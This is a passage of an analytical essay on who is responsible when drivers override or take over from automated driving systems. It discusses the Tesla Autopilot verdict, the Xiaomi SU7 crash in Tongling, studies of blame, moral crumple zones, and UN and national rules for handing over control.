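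These concessions are good evidence against McGee but weaker evidence in Tesla's defense. The plaintiffs did not need to show that he would certainly have driven carefully without Autopilot, only that its defects were a substantial factor in their injuries. Someone can be in the best position to prevent a crash in its last five seconds and still not be its only cause. The override explains why the cruise control would not brake, but not why the car sounded no warning when it had detected a vehicle in its path.

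In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Before this trial, Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in a litigated case, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

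Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the award violated basic Florida law and that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

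The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report. They asked the court to cancel the award, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement imposes the same limit.

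The limit would help Tesla only if the court applies it to the company's own share of the compensation, about $43 million. The limit would then be three times that share, or about $129 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $172 million. If the court used the full compensation for both victims, also about $129 million before the division of fault, the limit would be $387 million and the $200 million award would stand.

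### Tongling: about a second to take over

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing all three people in it. With the driver dead, the first detailed account of the last few seconds came from the manufacturer. Xiaomi published this timeline on 1 April:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
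| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turning the wheel 22 degrees left and pressing the brake pedal 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree right of centre and the brake pedal is at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

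Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi said the last speed it could confirm before impact was about 97 km/h.

The driver was already supposed to be watching the road. The message told her about an obstacle and did not explicitly tell her to take over, but at that speed it amounted to a takeover request. She responded in about one second, much faster than the average in takeover studies. (The published times are in whole seconds, so her true response could have been noticeably shorter or longer.)

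The car probably warned her too late for most drivers to stop. In two to four seconds, a car slowing from 116 to 97 km/h covers roughly 60 to 120 metres. Stopping from 116 km/h takes 65 metres when braking at 8 m/s², so at the short end even instant full braking would not have been enough. At the long end, she would have had to reach full braking within about 1.6 seconds of the warning.

The brake pedal was at only 31% and then 38%, which suggests that she could have braked harder, although pedal travel is not the same as braking force and she was also trying to steer. Traffic in China keeps right, so the diversion was to her left, and she probably first turned the wheel to follow it or avoid the barrier. Slowing to 97 km/h removed about 30% of the car's kinetic energy, but the impact was still very severe.

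Xiaomi also said that the automatic emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The driver may not have known this, in which case she could reasonably have expected more help from the car than it was designed to give.

The timeline doesn't show how far away the barrier was when the car detected it, or how hard the system would have braked if she had not taken over. It also doesn't show whether she saw the roadworks before the warning or looked up only when she heard it. Xiaomi said it had given the driving data to the police, but the company chose which data to include in the timeline.

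### If the drivers had not intervened

| | Katy | Key Largo | Tongling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the driver took | Speed, perhaps steering | Speed | Speed and steering |
| Time from the override or takeover to impact | Several seconds | Over a minute | About 1 to 3 seconds |
| Likely result without it | No crash | A slower crash, or none | Probably still a crash |

In Katy, the driver's input probably created the danger. The car had been slowing down and starting to turn away from the house, and it sped up because his foot pressed the accelerator all the way down. The same conclusion holds whether he was impatient, confused the pedals or fainted, although each explanation would lead to a very different judgement of him.

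McGee's input made an existing danger worse. Without it, the car would have approached the junction at 45 mph, with about half the kinetic energy it had at 62 mph. The cruise control could also have braked for the Tahoe, though nobody has shown that it would have. If it had not, the car would still have run the stop sign, because Autopilot was not designed to stop there and McGee was not looking.

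The Tongling driver was trying to avoid a danger that the car had already warned her about. She had good reason to brake, even if the system might have braked harder, because she could not know whether it would and had no time to find out.

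## Who is to blame after an override

An override can help cause a crash without anyone being at fault, and somebody may still have to pay for the damage. Suppose a woman supervising a Level 2 car sees a cyclist wobble near the kerb, and she brakes. The system had detected the cyclist and would have passed him safely. A van following at a proper distance slides on a patch of ice and hits her car, injuring her neck.

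Causal responsibility is about what made a difference. Her braking made a difference, because the van would not have hit her otherwise, and so did the ice. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and here nobody does, since she had a good reason to brake and the van driver was careful. Legal responsibility is about who has to pay or face punishment. In some countries the van owner's insurer would have to pay for her injury even though the van driver did nothing wrong. So "the woman who braked", "nobody" and "the van's owner" can all be correct answers to the question of who was responsible.

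People who hear about a crash tend not to distinguish who caused it from who is to blame. In the experiments described next, participants gave similar ratings for blame and causation.

### How people judge a human and a machine that share control

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which one driver could override another. In one story, a self-driving car carries a man called Hank along a two-lane road. It rounds a bend, a pedestrian is walking in its lane, and its brakes fail. The other lane is empty, but the car does not change lanes. Hank could override it but decides not to, and the car kills the pedestrian. The researchers call this a missed intervention.

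In the "bad intervention" story, the pedestrian is in the other lane. The car correctly stays in its lane, but Hank overrides it and swerves into the pedestrian. In other versions, Hank drives and the software can override him, or two humans or two machines fill both roles.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 786 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read both stories about one type of car, then rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, on scales up to 100. These averages combine the two ratings:

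| Main driver | Backup who could override | Bad intervention: main driver | Bad intervention: backup | Missed intervention: main driver | Missed intervention: backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Human | Human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

After a bad intervention, participants put most of the blame on whoever had swerved, and it made little difference whether that was a human or the software. After a missed intervention, they blamed humans about 17 points more than machines, mainly because they were lenient towards machines paired with a human. A machine acting as main driver got 68 points of blame when its backup was another machine but only 57 when its backup was a human, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

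These participants therefore didn't judge a human's bad override more harshly than a machine's. But Hank swerves into a man even though he can see that staying in his lane will hurt nobody. His rating of 87 is unsurprising, and it is a poor guide to how people would judge a driver who swerved because of a reasonable mistake.

Awad and Levine (2020), the published version of this research, reports five studies. In all of them, people blamed the human more than the car after a missed intervention, but the gap varied. It was about 17 points in the first two studies and under 4 in the third, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. (The 2018 version found no reliable gap in that study, but the later analysis left out ratings of the car's programmer.) In the last two studies, where the stories looked like newspaper articles, the gap was 11 points among 375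 people on Mechanical Turk and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

Those two studies used the same materials, so their results probably differ because of who took part. Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards absolving the manufacturer when human and machine both err, and suggest federal safety standards as a remedy. A gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for that expectation, and the Benavides jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

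Later work shows that the pattern depends on the situation. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied cases in driving, medicine and the military where a human and a machine acted independently. In their first two studies, participants blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed it, to the same extent whether the norm-breaker was a human or a machine. A duty to supervise can't fully explain why humans sometimes get more blame than machines, because Awad and Levine's participants also blamed the human more when the machine was the supervisor.

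### Whether ability to intervene makes a difference

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people excuse a driver who was less able to act. They gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five stories. In every story a partially automated car suddenly asks its driver to take over, she fails to, and it crashes. Depending on the story, she has been watching the road, choosing a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

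Participants recognised that the distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control. They still blamed her about 10 points more than the attentive driver, and they didn't shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. Whether she had chosen a distraction or her mind had wandered made no clear difference. Responsibility ratings were an estimated 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver.

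Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch a culpability gap, because they think a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the outcome. That principle is too lenient on the driver reading the news. She was unable to respond because she chose to read, and a supervising driver has a duty to stay able to intervene. The principle is much more persuasive for the driver whose mind wandered, since nobody decides to daydream. It is harder to defend the participants for treating the two drivers alike than for blaming the first.

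Agreement among participants wouldn't settle who deserves blame. Of the 250, 137 had never driven with partial automation and 64 rarely did, and the researchers did not tell participants how badly people monitor it. It is also unclear what a participant means by blaming a car. Awad and Levine point out that people can blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes without thinking that anyone should be punished. The ratings are useful for predicting how a jury or the public might react, but they don't show whether that reaction is fair.

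### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for one kind of unfair reaction, in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. This blame protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's main examples is an override. On 28 March 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. Backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, and the available readings suggested that there was too much water, so the operators switched the pumps off. More than a third of the core melted.

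The override was clearly a cause. A journalist later said in a television documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators hadn't intervened. But the operators had acted on misleading instruments, and the managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Early headlines still blamed human error. The idea of a crumple zone fits the operators well, because they could reach the switches but had no good way of knowing not to use them.

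Elish's description fits the operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe less well. Uber's software had serious faults, but within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged. That does look like blame moving from a company to its nearest employee. But the operator had been streaming television, and she would have had a real chance to brake if she had been watching the road. She deserves blame for that, though it doesn't reduce Uber's. If she had been watching and the car had suddenly swerved at someone half a second before impact, blaming her would have been a pure case of what Elish describes.

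The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, were only partly to blame. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed over control. The pilots had about four minutes to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which is basic flying. But the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the correct action set off the warning. The pilots could have saved the aircraft, but its design made that much harder than it should have been.

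Human operators do not always become crumple zones that absorb the blame for a machine's failure. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the story became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. After an override, the pedal data may become public first, as they did three days after the Katy crash, while the reasons for the driver's action and the system's behaviour take much longer to establish.

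Approval rules can have the same effect. Under American certification rules, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned. Banks and colleagues make a similar criticism of crash investigations that examine each part separately. If every part works, "human error" is the only explanation left, even when the fault lay in how the parts and the driver worked together.

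### What a driver accepts by agreeing to supervise

The obvious reply is that nobody forced the driver to use the system. Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants argued that the driver had made a voluntary commitment and should have known what the manual required. This is a good argument against a Level 2 driver who enjoys the convenience and then ignores the road. Unlike the night shift at Three Mile Island, who could not switch off the plant, she can switch the system off whenever she likes.

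Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) that a person's duty to intervene is legitimate only if she has a real chance of fulfilling it, even if she agreed to it. If the state publicly blames her for a death she could not have prevented, it tells a damaging falsehood about her, which they call a form of defamation. They cite German figures of about one injury crash per 1.46 million kilometres of driving, or one every 97 years for someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year. They doubt that an idle person could stay alert for something so rare.

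They were discussing fully autonomous cars, and a Level 2 car needs help far more often than once a century, but the same principle applies. A driver can accept only burdens that she knows about and can manage. She has not accepted the risk of a limit that the handbook leaves out, such as BlueCruise being designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when her car is travelling above 65 mph. Her agreement also cannot bind the pedestrian, who never agreed to rely on her attention.

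Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also separate accepting blame from accepting costs. Everyone who uses an autonomous car exposes others to some risk, even if using one is not wrong. They therefore consider a scheme in which all users share the cost of crashes, perhaps through a tax or compulsory insurance. Under a similar scheme, a driver whose sensible override turns out badly could pay a slightly higher premium, along with everyone else who drives such cars, without being called careless.

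### Blaming the car for one's own act

A driver can also exploit sympathy for people who are blamed for an automated system's failures. In the first Awad study, Hank got 87 points of blame when he swerved into the pedestrian himself and 19 when the software overrode him and did it. A driver who could persuade people that the car had made the fatal swerve would escape most of the blame. The Katy driver told officers that his Tesla had been on autopilot, but he had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

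A driver who has confused the pedals or the modes may be sincere when she blames the car. Her belief may excuse her to some extent, but it doesn't mean the car caused the crash.

Awad and Levine worry that people may learn to drive in ways that shift blame to the machine. They might choose not to correct a mistake that the car makes when it overrides them. If courts excused every driver whose system was engaged, a driver who saw danger would be legally safer doing nothing than intervening. A fair rule would therefore excuse drivers based on what the system did and what they could see, and give little weight to whether the system was on.

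### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

Sometimes no human seems to deserve the blame, because the driver had no real chance to intervene and the engineers could not have predicted what the software would do, perhaps because it had learned its behaviour from data. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It differs from a moral crumple zone, in which people fill the gap by blaming whoever happens to be nearest. Banks and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may end up fully accountable without having any control.

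The gap in responsibility may be smaller than it looks. A manufacturer can deserve blame for selling a product whose behaviour near pedestrians it can't predict, even if it didn't foresee the particular crash. The manufacturer may have a good defence if it tested the system thoroughly and the failure was very unlikely.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control as a way to prevent such gaps. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The system's behaviour must follow the reasons of the relevant humans (tracking), and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one human (tracing).

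The tracking condition requires a car to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans, so an override that always works is not enough to satisfy it. If a driver brakes for a child and the car slows at once, the car has tracked the driver's reason. If the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, a car that speeds up has followed the pedal input without tracking the driver's reason. If a driver steers at a pedestrian on purpose, the relevant humans include the pedestrian, so a car that resists the steering may satisfy the condition better than one that follows it.

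Tracing responsibility for a crash is easy when a driver floors the accelerator knowing that the car may then not brake for obstacles. It is harder when the driver presses lightly to help the car away from a junction and doesn't know that this affects its braking. At least part of the responsibility then lies with the people who designed the pedal to affect both acceleration and braking. If they didn't understand the effect either, the system was not under meaningful human control, and the mistake was putting it on the road in that state. Regulators can use this analysis to identify what to fix, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the damages.

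A manufacturer might try to satisfy the tracing condition by writing in the terms of use that the driver is responsible for everything. This would formally meet the condition, but it would make the driver a moral crumple zone, blamed for outcomes they had little control over. Later researchers have closed this loophole by also requiring that humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome, and that the responsible person know they are responsible.

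### Feeling in control and being in control

George and colleagues tried to measure this kind of control by comparing what drivers did with how they felt. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, and the drivers could control only the steering. On every automated run, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit the rider if the driver had not intervened.

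Each driver did four runs in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In traded control, the driver could take full control by applying a light force to the wheel, and the automation gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for a second. After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task".

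In shared control, the drivers reacted faster and tended to feel more in control. But once the researchers accounted for the mode, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that drivers notice a late correction more because it has to be bigger. How responsible drivers felt was not clearly linked to how often they took over or how far they moved the car from its planned path.

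The more the wheel opposed their steering, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The automation was following a recorded path and did not understand their intentions at all. One driver said that feeling forced into certain moves under shared control made them feel less responsible.

The researchers treat these results as preliminary because the drivers were few, were similar in age, and knew that the automation might fail. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about drivers' testimony after a crash. Statements such as "I was in full control" or "the car took over" are evidence of how the driver felt, which may not match what the driver's hands were doing.

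### When a reasonable override makes things worse

A driver can be right to intervene even if a replay later shows that the system would have braked in time. Suppose she swerves and injures the people in another car. If braking was clearly safer and she had time to recognize that, she deserves some blame for swerving, but none for taking over without waiting to see whether the system would brake.

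The manufacturer may also deserve some of the blame. If its system regularly brakes so late that an attentive driver can't tell whether it will brake at all, it will provoke needless overrides. Showing drivers earlier that the car has detected an obstacle might prevent many of them. If the system rarely brakes that late, the manufacturer has a much better defence.

Moral blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. When two humans shared the car in the Awad study, participants gave each of them about 74 points of blame out of 100 after a missed intervention. In other crashes, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The percentages a court uses to divide damages do have to add up to 100%, which makes them a poor measure of a driver's character. A driver with a small fault can end up with a large share because nobody else did anything worse.

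The people in the other car need compensation whether or not the driver who overrode the automation was to blame. Insurance can pay them without a finding that she drove badly, and statutory immunity can protect some users of automated cars from prosecution. Paying victims only when someone was found to be at fault would pressure courts to find blame where there was none.

### When the design invites misuse

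Drivers learn what a system can do from its name, advertising and salespeople, as well as from the manual. Banks and colleagues report that a Tesla representative initially told the researcher Mica Endsley that the company's automated systems were 100% reliable. Elish recounts that in 2015 Elon Musk said of new Tesla software, "It's almost to the point where you can take your hands off," while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. A driver who hears both messages may well remember the first because it is more exciting.

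A manufacturer that expects a particular misuse and could cheaply prevent it deserves blame when the misuse happens. Blaming the manufacturer doesn't have to reduce the driver's blame. A driver who knows she must watch the road but reads her messages anyway is just as careless even if the manufacturer made it easy.

A driver's share of the blame should shrink when the design misled her about what she was doing. Tesla advises drivers to press the accelerator lightly when the car hesitates. If a driver does this and the car then fails to brake for a cyclist, she has used the pedal roughly as the company proposed, although the manual also warns about the effect on braking. Tesla's advice doesn't cover a driver who holds the pedal down to go at twice the speed limit.

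One reasonable objection is that manufacturers can't answer for every foolish thing people do. If they had to, they might remove useful controls, including the accelerator override. A fair test is whether many ordinarily careful people would make the same mistake. Manufacturers are well placed to know because their cars can record how drivers use the system, so after thousands of similar incidents they can hardly call another one unforeseeable.

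### When missing data prevent an answer

Sometimes the record is missing, and nobody can establish whether the system was on or had warned the driver. A court then has to decide who loses. One option is to presume that the record would have been unfavourable to the party that held it, usually the manufacturer.

Suppose ten manufacturers each lose the record of a crash, and six of those records would have shown that the car gave no warning. If the injured people must prove there was no warning and have no other evidence, all ten fail, six of them wrongly. If the courts presume there was no warning, all ten manufacturers lose on that point, four of them wrongly. The presumption produces fewer errors here only because more than half of the missing records would have helped the injured people, and nobody knows the proportion in real cases.

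The stronger argument for the presumption is that it gives a company good reason to build recorders that survive crashes and to search carefully when someone asks for the data. Only the company can do these things, since an injured pedestrian has no say in what a car stores. Without the presumption, the company can gain by losing a damaging record or searching for it badly.

The main argument against this presumption is that data can be lost without anyone being at fault. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing, and investigators never found out why. A careless presumption would also punish companies that record a lot and sometimes lose some of it, but not those that record nothing. The driver may also have caused the gap by refusing to share data.

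In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. If the party was only careless, the judge can order milder measures to repair the harm. This protects honest companies, but to get the presumption, an injured person must prove what someone at the manufacturer intended, which may be harder than proving what the car did.

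A narrower presumption would deal with most of these objections. It would apply when a party had a duty to make or keep the record, so a party could not avoid it by recording nothing. It would cover only the fact the record should have shown, and other evidence could rebut it. If the record of warnings were missing, for example, the court would presume that the car gave none, but the injured person would still have to show that a warning could have made a difference.

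In a criminal trial, no such presumption should help convict a driver, because the prosecution has to prove its case. Missing data might instead give the jury a reason to doubt that she overrode the system. In a civil case, the presumption should apply to both sides, including a driver who wipes her dashcam after the crash.

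## Rules for handing over control

Vehicle regulations set the requirements a car must meet before manufacturers can sell it, such as how long it must keep driving after a takeover request. Who pays or faces prosecution after a crash depends instead on each country's traffic, criminal and insurance law, which isn't always consistent with the vehicle regulations.

Three UN regulations deal with handovers. Regulation 171 covers Level 2, and Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping at Level 3. Both are in force. Regulation 185 covers automated driving at Level 3 and above. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 together with Global Technical Regulation 26, which has much the same technical content.

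Regulation 185 should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new framework would enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for this regulation. The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, describes it as a template that each country can choose to put into its own law. The United States and China take part only on that basis.

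### Whether the person can always override

Under UNECE Regulation 171, a Level 2 system assists the driver "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time", and any use of the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission to intervene counts as an override.

The introduction to Regulation 157 contains a similar promise, but the detailed provisions qualify it. Because a Level 3 user may be reading, UNECE requires protection against switching the system off by accident, such as requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car must also make sure that the driver is holding the steering wheel. To take control by steering, the driver has to exceed a set force for a set time, and that threshold depends on whether the driver seems attentive. Presumably a driver who is watching the road can take control with a lighter turn than one who is looking at her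 phone.

If the car is in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off automated driving until the risk of collision has passed. This provision and the one that lets the car suppress a dangerous input are exceptions to "at any time".

When a driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually. Switching off the Level 3 system must not switch off emergency braking or stability control.

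The new rules may let automated systems resist human override more than before. Inside Global Tech gives "disabling manual controls" while the system drives as an example of a safeguard against misuse. That would be hard to reconcile with the older promise that the driver can take over in a Level 3 car, where the driver is the fallback, but it makes sense in a Level 4 car carrying only passengers.

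In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed that a car that needs no fallback user should begin a handover only if it can judge that the person is available to drive. They thought Regulation 185 could be read as requiring a handover whenever a user asks for one. Under their proposal, a Level 4 car could keep control when an owner who has been drinking asks to drive. UNECE's working group discussed the proposal in October.

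### How much warning the driver gets

After issuing a takeover request, a car approved under Regulation 157 must keep driving, normally for at least 10 seconds, before it starts to stop by itself. If the point where it will reach its limits is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

The distance this takes is easy to work out. A car travelling at speed v covers 10v in the 10 seconds. It then needs v²/(2 × 4) to stop at 4 m/s², which is the hardest braking the regulation normally lets the manoeuvre aim for. The request must therefore come at least

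10v + v²/8

before the limit. At 60 km/h, the top speed in the original regulation, that is about 200 metres. At 130 km/h, which later amendments allow, it is about 520 metres.

An unexpected obstacle can leave the driver with less than 10 seconds of clear road. The original regulation requires the car to detect what is ahead of it from at least 46 metres away, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 2.8 seconds. If the car first detects an obstacle at that distance, the system has to deal with it while the takeover request is still running. The car must therefore keep handling hazards during the 10 seconds, and the driver isn't guaranteed any particular distance. After a severe failure, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre at once, which could leave the driver with almost no time to take over first.

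The request for the driver to take over must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. Anything unrelated to driving that the driver was doing on the car's screens must be stopped as soon as the request begins.

The car also has to check beforehand that the driver could respond. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it finds her unavailable, it warns her, and after 15 seconds without a response it issues a takeover request. It also issues one if she unbuckles her belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If she faints just after passing these checks, the car might not issue a takeover request for 45 seconds, and it would normally wait another 10 seconds before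 beginning to stop. This delay is tolerable only because the system is supposed to drive competently throughout.

Regulation 171 gives a Level 2 driver no such period, because she should already be watching. The 2026 rules take a third approach, requiring manufacturers to argue in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence, that their system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the draft technical regulation sets no "objective and quantitative performance requirements". A manufacturer can therefore allow more time where the traffic is complicated, which is consistent with the research on takeover times, but drivers and courts have no simple number to hold the manufacturer to.

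There is also some doubt about when the warning begins. Canada and its co-sponsors want Regulation 185 to state that an advance notice telling the user to get ready does not start the handover. BMW's message that Personal Pilot would end "soon" looks like a notice of this kind. If such a notice counted as the start, a manufacturer could claim to have given 20 seconds' warning when the car had told the driver to take over for only the last 10.

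### What the car does if nobody responds

Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver ignores a request to take over slows down, normally within its lane, and turns on its hazard lights. Once stopped, it may not move off again without manual input. Regulation 171 also requires a Level 2 car to come to a complete stop if the driver does not take the necessary control despite its warnings. However, a Level 2 system need not be able to handle everything it meets while stopping.

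Stopping in a live lane is safer than carrying on with nobody in charge, but it is still risky. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 involved cars that had stopped on a motorway. Regulation 185 requires a car to reach a "mitigated risk condition", and Canada has proposed listing a lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of where the car might stop.

Under China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, a Level 3 car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the user fails to take over, and it must be able to change lanes to do so rather than only stop in its lane, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Changing lanes is also risky, so the requirement is an improvement only if the system can reliably detect traffic approaching from behind.

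### What counts as a completed takeover

Under Regulation 157, a driver can end the system's control during a takeover request by overriding it, either by steering or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. If she just takes hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if it confirms that she is attentive. It is enough that her eyes are mainly on the road or on the mirrors, or that her head is turned mainly towards the driving task.

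The check is therefore weaker for the driver who most needs it. A driver who wakes with a start and wrenches the wheel may get control by force alone, whereas one who takes it calmly has to look up first. The car should, however, require more force if the driver seems inattentive.

Regulation 185 distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. If a feature relies on one, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. This check includes where the user is looking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters changed the wording in May 2026 to require that the user's gaze be on "the", rather than "a", driving task relevant area.

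The change of one word matters because of the accompanying guidance, which divides the area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, the user may have to look at one zone or several. In a slow queue, a look through the windscreen might be enough. Before a handover that requires a lane change, the user should also have checked a mirror. The guidance is not yet official. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

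A gaze check shows only where someone's eyes are pointing. The Philadelphia driver passed one with what was probably a phone in front of her face. Canada and its co-sponsors therefore want the user to be physically in position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Starting to slow smoothly for the roadworks is much better evidence that a driver understands the scene than just looking up.

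They also want control to pass gradually. The automated system would keep the car safe until the handover was complete, reducing its control as the user took over and increasing it again if the car's response was becoming unsafe. This should prevent some bad swerves. Because the takeover would no longer happen at a single moment, a court would have to decide who was driving while it was under way.

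These proposals would fix rules that the forum had only just adopted, and the drafters knew that the rules would need fixing. In May 2026, before the vote, the drafting group listed deactivation as a subject for future work, along with the transition from automated to assisted driving, in which a Level 3 car would drop to Level 2 instead of handing full control to the driver. In December 2025, Germany and Britain had proposed allowing this transition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

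The idea is attractive because a driver who has just looked up from a film still gets help with steering. The danger is mode confusion. The car would feel much the same as it did before, but she would now have to watch the road and would be responsible for whatever the car did. A successor group was due to start work in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and to deliver its proposals by January 2029.

### When legal responsibility passes

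In a Level 2 car, responsibility stays with the driver. Regulation 171 states that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility", and it relies on the driver to make up for the system's weaknesses. For example, a system may not be able to comply with every country's traffic rules, and the regulation treats the driver's continued involvement as the remedy. It leaves the driver's legal duties to national law.

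For higher levels of automation, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not move to the user while the system is driving. Countries vary widely in how far they apply this principle.

Britain has gone furthest. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which grew out of a 2022 joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, creates a new legal role called the user-in-charge. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a study for the government, describes the user-in-charge as a person in the vehicle who can operate the controls while a self-driving feature is engaged but who is not a driver. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, but can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the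 regulator pursues the company that vouched for it.

When the car issues a takeover request, a transition period begins. The period must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must be able to respond safely if she doesn't. Her immunity ends when she takes control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first. If she ignores the request, she can therefore become answerable as a driver while the car is still bringing itself to a stop.

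The two commissions also thought that a user-in-charge should have no duty to respond to events, such as a burst tyre, without a takeover request. If the car can't detect a burst tyre, the company that put the car on the road is at fault.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers have to bring its parts into force separately. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in Britain can rely on the immunity in late 2026. Drivers using BlueCruise could not rely on it even if the Act were fully in force, because BlueCruise is a Level 2 system.

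Since 2017, **Germany's** Road Traffic Act has treated a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver even while the system steers. She may turn away from the road, but she must stay receptive enough to take over. She must resume control without delay if the system requests it, or if she should recognize from obvious circumstances that it can no longer work as intended. Autonomous Vehicle International overstates this duty when it says that the driver must continue to monitor the driving process. The same article says she may read her emails, which she could hardly do while monitoring continuously.

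Germany's "obvious circumstances" rule is its clearest difference from the British approach. If smoke is coming from the bonnet and the car has issued no takeover request, a German driver has a duty to act, but a British user-in-charge would have no such duty. The German rule is closer to what most people would expect of each other, but the British one is easier to apply because it avoids disputes about what someone watching a film should have noticed.

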